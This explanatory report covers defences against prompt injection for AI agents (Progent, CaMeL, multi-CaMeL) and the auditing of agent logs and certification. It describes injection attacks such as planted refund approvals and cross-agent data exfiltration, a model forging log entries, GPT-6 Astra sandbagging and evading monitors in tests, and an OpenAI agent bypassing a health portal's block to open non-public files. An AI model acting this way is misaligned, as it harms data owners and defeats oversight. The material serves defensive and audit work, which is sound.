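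A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, which is a problem for fixed rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model read the user's request and write a policy listing the tools the agent may call and the values it may give them. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

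The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. Software called a solver compares the new policy with the old one, and the change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, so an instruction planted in an email can't widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little effect on ordinary tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. AgentDojo consists of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed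 approval, so the review should take little time.

Progent does not cover harmful text in an agent's replies or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues therefore excluded two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results may loosen a policy during an update. The approval step guards against this loosening only if the approver pays attention.

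AgenticRei, a prototype that Joshi and colleagues described in June 2026, represents each action as an actor, an operation and a target. It blocks any action that no rule permits, even when the gate that checks actions fails. Its rules can also cover categories, so a ban on reading health information applies to genetic test results without anyone listing them.

AgenticRei's main addition is rules that impose duties on an agent. For example, a rule can let an agent make a large payment once a treasury officer has approved it, and require the agent to file a report with the authorities within 15 days. AgenticRei can reliably record this duty, but it can't make the agent fulfil it. It can only track the deadline and alert someone when the deadline passes. This is the usual difficulty with liveness properties.

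In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds to make each decision. Joshi and colleagues have not tested it on an attack benchmark, so it has no success rate to compare with Progent's. AgenticRei also only simulates credential checks.

The refund agent has a narrow job, so a few fixed rules written by hand would probably suit it best. Progent's changing policies make more sense for an assistant whose next task could be almost anything.

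### A purchasing agent

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding whether a rule belongs in a gate. A rule is a good candidate if the harm must be prevented in advance, software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little human judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the outcome leaves clear evidence.

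Koch applies them to an agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is easy to enforce because software can look up each order's vendor on a list. "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" is also a good candidate because the gate needs only the amount and a record of who approved the purchase.

A limit on single orders, like a cap on single refunds, is easy to get around, for example by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders. A gate can add up recent orders from the same vendor, but someone has to choose the period it covers, such as a day or a month.

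Two other requirements are partly enforceable. The agent may use only the systems it needs for purchasing, and a gate can enforce this once someone has decided which systems those are. Every action that changes something must also be attributable and replayable. Software has to log these actions as they happen, but people can replay and review them only afterwards.

Koch rates the last requirement, that supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and contestable, as a poor candidate for a gate. A purchase order doesn't show whether the ranking behind it was fair, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh price against reliability or support for small suppliers. Fairness also partly depends on how the agent would have ranked the same offer from a different supplier, which a single run can't show. A supplier's ability to contest the result depends on what the company does after the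 agent has finished.

The company could replace the requirement with a precise rule, such as "always compare three quotes". The agent could then obey the rule every time and still put the same favoured supplier first. Koch warns against this substitution and would handle fairness through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Nobody has tested the method on a live deployment, but its results on these examples fit the theory well.

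### When the check depends on meaning

A gate checks an action's form, not whether it makes sense. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an unusually strict gate that limits the model's choice of each token, so the model can't write out a forbidden action. Sharma acknowledges that a harmful action in the correct form would still go through, with a clean compliance record. An example is an undeserved $80 refund on a real order.

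Companies therefore also use classifiers, which estimate whether a text contains an injected instruction. That depends on the text's meaning, which may be unclear from the words alone. For example, "Support has approved a full refund" could be an employee's honest note or a customer's attack. Any classifier will make some mistakes, and because attacks are rare, most of its alerts may be false.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless actions. A million actions include 100 attacks, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, about one in a hundred, are for real attacks.

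Catching every attack would barely change the share of alerts that are real, because harmless actions trigger nearly all the alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

If the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, staff would see about 100 false alarms for each real attack. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them would take five hours a day, and staff who nearly always find nothing may stop looking carefully. Blocking every flagged action automatically would avoid the reviews, but about 100 legitimate actions would fail each day.

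The alerts are still useful, because a flagged action is about a hundred times as likely to be an attack as an average one. The shop could respond by requiring approval for any further refunds in that conversation, which would inconvenience an honest customer only slightly. A second classifier with the same error rates could also help. If the two made mistakes independently, about half of the actions that both flagged would be real attacks, but classifiers can make the same mistakes, just as AI reviewers can.

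Existing classifiers can be much worse than the one in this example. Shi and colleagues tried three injection detectors on AgentDojo and found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. On the WebGuard benchmark, cited by Koch, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites.

### Tracking where data came from

The honest note and the attack have different authors, and software can track who wrote each one even when it can't interpret the words. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses this idea to defend against prompt injection.

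According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information such as an email address, but can't use any tools. An instruction planted in that text can therefore give the program a wrong value but can't add a step.

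Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. For example, the policy might let the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

The shop could use the same method to require that any refund approval come from its staff system. An approval in a delivery note would fail the check, however convincing it was, because the note comes from a customer. Software would only have to look up where the approval came from, so the shop would not have to judge whether the note is an attack.

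*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that controls only whether an agent may send email. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from.

Labels don't show whether a value is true, though. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle is still the correct source for the complaint. CaMeL and Progent also assume that the person giving the instructions is trustworthy. This assumption suits a personal assistant better than a shop's public chat, where the customer may be the attacker. The shop would probably have to write the refund program itself and treat everything the customer types as untrusted.

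The method also blocks some legitimate tasks. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A rule against untrusted recipients blocks the message because the address comes from an untrusted source, even though there is no attack.

To compare the two systems, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no planted instructions.

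| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Both blocked it | 17 |
| Both allowed it, but the plan did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |

CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The 17 tasks that both systems blocked are the clearest examples of the security rules preventing harmless work, because none of them involved an attack. The 22 failed plans may be due more to the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small. The experiment didn't include an unprotected agent, so it can't show the total number of tasks that failed because of the defence.

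Other researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces agents' usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues write that it makes agents less useful. CaMeLoT can reduce the waste somewhat, because it rejects a bad plan before the agent makes any tool calls and can ask the model for a better one. This repair step was mostly switched off in the comparison.

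The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data to both Julie and the outsider.

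Each agent followed its own rules, but the label on the planted text was lost when one agent passed the text to another. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, preserves the labels by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the loss is modest for the strongest models.

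The nearly perfect 0.2% figure could easily mislead an auditor, because the Slack example shows that an attacker who knows how the agents exchange messages can still get through. An audit of a system with several agents should therefore trace how labels pass between them, as well as count successful attacks.

### AIUC-1's requirements by checkability

Joshi and colleagues match several parts of AIUC-1, including its limits on unauthorised actions and tool calls, to rules that AgenticRei could enforce. They claim only that these rules would help a company show that it meets the part of the standard that governs actions.

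A single requirement usually covers several things, some easier to check than others. The table below splits AIUC-1's main security requirements (July 2026 text) by how easily each part can be checked. "Enforceable" means that software can block a breach before it happens, if someone has written a precise rule. Some of these measures are optional in AIUC-1, so a certified company may not have them. A buyer would also need proof that the blocking software was active.

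| Requirement | Enforceable | Detectable with error | Not checkable at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A003 Data access | The agent reads only records that its role and the current customer allow | Unusual use of permitted records | Whether the company set sensible permissions |
| A006 Personal data leaks | Data from customer records goes only to approved recipients | Personal details in free text | Leaks that appear only when someone compares several runs |
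| A008 Secrets | The payment key never enters the model's input | Passwords that users paste into messages | Whether staff handle secrets carefully elsewhere |
| B001 and D004 Adversarial testing | None | None | How well the agent resists attacks that nobody has tried |
| B002 and B005 Attack detection and input filtering | Every input passes through the filter | Whether a text is an attack | How many attacks the filter missed |
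| B006 Unauthorised actions | The agent contacts only approved services | Misuse of a permitted service | Whether the company approved the right services |
| B008 Connections | Callers authenticate themselves and messages fit a fixed format | A stolen identity in use | Whether the sender of a genuine message had good reasons |
| B010 Generated code | The agent installs only approved packages | Known types of weakness | Whether the code is free of weaknesses |
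| D003 Tool calls | Approved tools, refund caps, approval before payment | Odd patterns within the limits | Whether the customer deserved the refund |
| E001–E003 Failure plans | None | None | Whether the plan would work in a real emergency |
| E004 Approval of changes | Only approved versions run | A drop in performance after a change | Whether the approver understood the change |
| E006 Due diligence on model providers | Only approved providers receive data | Unannounced changes to a model | How well the provider runs its own security |
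| E009 and E015 Logs | No action goes ahead without a log entry | Missing entries, by comparison with a second record | Whether the company chose to log the right things |

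## Whether the records of a running agent can be trusted

When the payment service blocks a $140 refund, it protects the shop immediately, but an auditor who arrives a month later can learn of the block only from a log. Before relying on that log, the auditor needs to know that it contains every relevant action, that nobody has altered it, that its entries come from the certified version of the agent, and that the company under audit was not the only party able to write it.

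A log can fail on one of these points and pass on the others. Suppose the refund agent issued 4,000 refunds in June. If its log lists 3,990, the log is incomplete, even if every entry is true. If an employee later changed an entry from $140 to $90, the log has the right number of entries but one of them is false. If the maker switched models on June 10, every entry after that describes an agent that nobody certified, even if the log is complete and accurate. A company that writes, stores and exports its own log could cause or hide any of these problems, so an auditor who has only that log can't rule them out.

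### When one party writes the whole record

The harness is the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Language models from two vendors made this assessment by reading the source code. Neither vendor's models found an exception, but a person might.

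A harness can accidentally leave events out of its records. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, these rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. A refund agent whose harness had the same flaw could try to issue six refunds at once and leave no record of the attempt.

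Reviewers often can't tell from reading a record whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy. One AI reviewer flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Clumsy forgeries would be easier to spot, because the researchers had refined their changes until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copies even with the originals beside them.

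When the AI reviewers labelled which of their quotations rested on more than the agent's own words, they also overestimated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A certifier that uses AI to read a client's logs should therefore be wary of the AI's own account of how well its conclusions are supported.

### Six claims and their evidence

Zhao lists six claims that companies commonly make about their agents, and the least evidence that would settle each one.

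| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Records from operation identify the same model, tool definitions and controls as the documentation | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
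| A person approves every external transmission | An independently recorded approval covers each action and its details, and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against a fingerprint that another party holds, and a second record to test for missing entries | Whether anyone could ever tamper with the log, and events that no second record covers |
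| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, results for each data source against a trivial method, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The approval claim shows why it matters who writes a record. Suppose the refund agent asks in its chat window whether to issue a $140 refund, someone clicks "yes", and the agent logs the click. The record of the approval then comes from the agent itself. Zhao would look instead for a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, that names the recipient and the amount. If the server's complete log contains no such grant, the refund broke the rule. If the shop has lost the server's log for that hour, nobody can tell whether the refund broke the rule, and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

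### Whether the deployed agent is the certified one

An agent's settings can change, so an auditor who reads them in July can't rely on them to show which version issued a refund in June. The records of that refund need to identify the model version, the tool definitions, and the version of each control, such as the rules in the policy gate. For tool definitions, the identifier can be a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file so that any edit to the file changes the code.

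Suppose the certificate covers version 3 of the refund rules, which caps refunds at $100. Of the 4,000 refunds in June, 3,400 carry the certified identifiers. The other 600, all issued after June 25, carry the identifier for version 4, which raised the cap to $1,000. The claim that the certified agent was in use all month is therefore false, and the auditor knows which refunds to examine more closely. The auditor could also use fingerprints to detect an attack that adds an instruction to the description of the address-changing tool, because the altered description would have a new fingerprint.

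This method needs a certificate that lists the versions it covers, and many companies would have no obvious source for that list. Zhao points out that NIST's draft templates for public AI documentation, from July 2026, cover only datasets and models and leave whole systems to future work, so a company could fill them out completely without mentioning its refund cap.

An identifier is also reliable only if its source is. The shop's software usually records the model name it requested, but the provider decides which model answers. When one provider began sending requests for a small Mistral model to a larger one, a log that copied the requested name would have named the wrong model from then on. The shop can vouch for its own rules and tool definitions much more easily than for the model.

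### Matching refunds in both directions

The payment processor, an outside company that moves the shop's money, keeps its own ledger of refunds. The auditor can compare this ledger with the agent's log. Here are the entries for a few minutes in June:

| Refund | Agent's log | Processor's ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-101 | $40 to account ending 1881 | $40 to account ending 1881 | The records agree |
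| R-102 | $80 to account ending 2207 | $80 to account ending 9054 | The money went to a different account |
| R-103 | No entry | $60 to account ending 4410 | A refund is missing from the log |
| R-104 | $60 to account ending 7316 | No entry | The log lists a refund that the processor never made |

Both records contain three refunds totalling $180, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. Checking each ledger entry against the log reveals R-103, and checking each log entry against the ledger reveals R-104. The auditor can find the problem with R-102 only if both records include the receiving account.

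Each mismatch can have an innocent explanation. R-104 may have failed, or reached the ledger after midnight. R-103 may be a refund that an employee issued by hand. If the employee and the agent use the same login at the processor, the ledger can't show which of them issued it. Zhao gives a similar example, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log lists three. The verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable" until some record shows who sent it. Giving the agent its own login would settle most such cases.

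Every relevant action must pass through the system that keeps the independent record. If the refund agent can also send customers $60 gift codes, the processor's ledger won't contain them, so a perfect match with the ledger is no evidence of how the agent used them. The ledger also omits actions that move no money. For emails the auditor would need the mail gateway's log, and for customer records the database's own log of who read what. Zhao suggests that guidance should recommend naming, in every deployment, a second system that keeps such a record for each class of consequential action.

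The auditor should also get the ledger directly from the processor, because the shop under audit could alter any spreadsheet it exports before handing it over.

Dai and colleagues tested the general idea on programming agents. Outside the harness, they kept a second record of messages to and from the model and of the programs the agent ran. Software then checked each record against the other. In their cleanest test, for which they fixed the rules before any runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented or rewritten material in the 84 unaltered records, though it did find real gaps in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 originals until the researchers widened the list of exceptions. A company that sets up such a comparison will probably spend some time on false alarms.

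Two further results also apply to refunds. A model that knew the rules tried to add false entries that would pass the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rules let one outside entry match two entries in the log. The researchers fixed this by counting each outside entry only once. An auditor should count each ledger entry only once too, or one real $60 refund could match two in the log.

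The researchers also had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The message record contained the false result, but the record of what the programs had done exposed the change in all 11 relevant runs. This is a reason to keep a refund agent's second record where the money moves rather than where the messages pass. The experiments used five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they demonstrate the method well but don't prove that it works at scale.

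### What signatures, identity and attestation prove

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If somebody edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But a company that holds the whole log can edit entry 50 and recompute all the later fingerprints. The chain becomes good evidence once another party holds a recent fingerprint, or checkpoint, because a rewritten chain won't match it. A digital signature also proves which key signed an entry.

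None of this shows that the entries were true or complete when the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half, but the chain passed verification in all of them.

Zhao proves the point about omissions by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent issues two approved refunds and logs both. In the other, it also issues a third refund without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. A verdict that every refund was approved would be wrong in the second history, and a verdict that some refund wasn't would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signing the log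 doesn't help, because the missing refund changes neither the entries nor their signatures.

AIUC-1's optional control on tamper-evident logs, under E015, mentions making gaps detectable. Numbering the entries helps only a little, because a missing number reveals a deleted entry but not an action that was never logged.

A record can also be incomplete because someone collected it badly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checks public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content, usually because it had stopped at a limit of about 8 megabytes. A fingerprint of partial content is still valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what the record was drawn from, and what it leaves out and why. An auditor who receives a file of exactly 10,000 refunds should ask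 whether the export tool stops at 10,000.

Verifiable identity ties an action to a particular agent. Sharma's proposed system uses SPIFFE, a standard that gives each piece of running software its own short-lived credential. The refund agent could use its credential to identify itself to the payment service, which could then record that the refund request came from this agent rather than from the parcel-tracking agent or an employee. The record would show which credential was used, but not whether the request was justified or whether someone had stolen the credential.

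Standards for agents' identities and records are still at an early stage. AIMS, a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would require tamper-evident audit records. It also states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not an authorisation. But the draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record, according to Zhao, include the action and not details such as the recipient. A company could therefore follow the draft and still have a log that doesn't show the wrong account in R-102.

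*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes regular attestations of a company's AI governance, each with a fingerprint on a public ledger. The attestations would have to come from someone who neither built nor operated the agent. The fingerprint would show that an attestation existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that it was true. Hillier acknowledges that the proposal does not address the safety of the AI systems themselves. Both this proposal and AIMS are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can replace or abandon and which impose no duties on anybody. A working group backs AIMS, while Hillier's draft is an individual submission.

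Hardware attestation goes further by letting an auditor confirm that the log came from a particular version of the software and that the shop did not write it by hand. A special processor runs the software in a protected area, measures the code it has loaded, and signs a report of that measurement. Attestation is the best available way to establish which version was running, but Ghanem and Al-Bander emphasise that it doesn't show the code behaved correctly. An attested copy of SWE-agent would presumably have dropped the same tool calls.

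The protected area may also exclude the model. In Sharma's design, the model runs on an ordinary processor and only the gate runs in the protected one. A company that uses a model over the internet could attest its own harness but would still have to trust the provider about the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that cryptographic proof of which model produced an output isn't yet practical for the largest models.

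### How independent is the audit?

The table sets out the three scales on which Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit, where the lowest grade counts.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and safeguards | The agent, which gives its own account |
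| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud service | Anyone who can fabricate a record before an outside witness receives its fingerprint |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI components | Only someone who can defeat the attestation hardware |

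If a company won't disclose which model its auditor's AI uses, the audit can score at most 1 on the middle scale. The payment processor's ledger is hard to place on the evidence scale because neither the shop nor the agent's maker can alter it, but it may have no signature or outside witness.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits would find faults missed by a hypothetical agent that checks purchase orders and invoices. They did not test the grades on a deployed agent. In one example, an internal team audits the agent using a second agent built on the same model and relies on the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, which leaves it about a 10% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, so the audit would report about 6% of the missed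 faults. It would never detect that an operator had rewritten the log, because its evidence would look the same whether or not that had happened.

An outside firm with a different model from the agent's, fixed rules for the calculations and attested records would find at least 77% of each type of fault. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and the 6% could range from 2% to 16% under other reasonable values. The comparison between two cheaper options may be more useful. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model would find about 9% of the hardest faults, while an internal team with a different model and attested records would find about 52%. On these assumptions, an organization with a limited budget would do better to spend it on attested records and a different model than on an outside reviewer that tends to miss the same faults as the agent.

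### Actions instead of stated reasoning

AIUC advises relying on execution records rather than on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It objects to three passages in the Financial Stability Board's draft that favour recording an AI system's reasoning. AIUC warns that such text can give "false assurance" about how an action came about, and that keeping it creates risks for privacy, security, legal privilege and proprietary information. Execution records of the refund attack would show that the agent read the delivery note, called the refund tool six times, passed the gate each time and moved $480. AIUC-1 is less strict, since it lists "reasoning traces where available" among the optional contents of logs.

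OpenAI's own findings support the advice. Its *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the reasoning can be monitored.

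These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company still monitors chains of thought internally, but concludes that auditors also need other methods.

Stated reasoning remains useful as a lead. If the refund agent writes "the note says support has approved this", an investigator knows to check that note. The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the note had no influence, and it becomes weaker as models get better at controlling what they write. Execution records can show that six refunds went out, but not always why.

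### A breach that took weeks to notice

Even a good log offers no protection until someone reads it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent in training was looking for data on Australian medical spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, a government statistics portal blocked its request, and the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics and that they did not believe the agent had seen anyone's personal medical information.

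OpenAI learned of the breach in August, at least a month after it happened. It notified the Australian government on September 10 by writing to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. Australia's systems had missed the breach too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

Neither article mentions a security certificate, so the incident is not evidence for or against AIUC-1 or any other scheme. It does show that having records doesn't ensure timely detection. OpenAI's later review could identify what its models had done, so some record must have existed. Comparing records limits the delay only if somebody does it often enough. A shop that matched its refunds against the processor's ledger every night would normally notice a missing entry within a day, while one that left this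 to its annual auditor might wait a year. The weeks-long delay between August and September 10 was a different failure, which no log could have prevented.

### What trustworthy records cost

Storage is the smallest problem. In the main test by Dai and colleagues, the outside record had to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but the version they kept was 2.78 times the size because it included repeated copies. If the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and each takes 50 kilobytes, its own log grows by about 18 gigabytes a year and the larger version of the outside record by about 51, which costs very little to store. Attestation can be a bigger problem because it takes time. Sharma puts each remote check at over 200 milliseconds, and suggests using one check for all of an agent's actions over a period such as a minute.

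Privacy is a harder problem because a full execution record of the refund agent contains customers' messages, addresses and complaints, and a second record could duplicate all of it. Zhao leaves privacy out of the method but recommends that the second record keep only the fields the auditor needs, with limits on access and retention. To match refunds, the auditor needs roughly the refund number, the time, the amount and the receiving account. An append-only log also causes difficulty when a customer asks the shop to delete her data. The shop could store personal details separately and keep only their cryptographic fingerprints in the log, but an auditor could then no longer read any details the shop had deleted.

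Fingerprints also help protect trade secrets. If an agent's maker doesn't want outsiders to see the system prompt, a fingerprint can show that the prompt hasn't changed since certification without revealing its text. Someone still has to read the prompt at least once to judge its quality.

Access to the independent record may be the biggest obstacle for a scheme like AIUC-1, which mostly certifies the companies that make agents. The refund ledgers belong to the shops that use the agent and to their payment processors. A maker with 300 customers would need permission from each one before its auditor could check that the agent logs every refund. A shop can arrange this check for its own deployment with one request to its processor. Zhao advises buyers to find out before signing whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can get the agent's side of the records.
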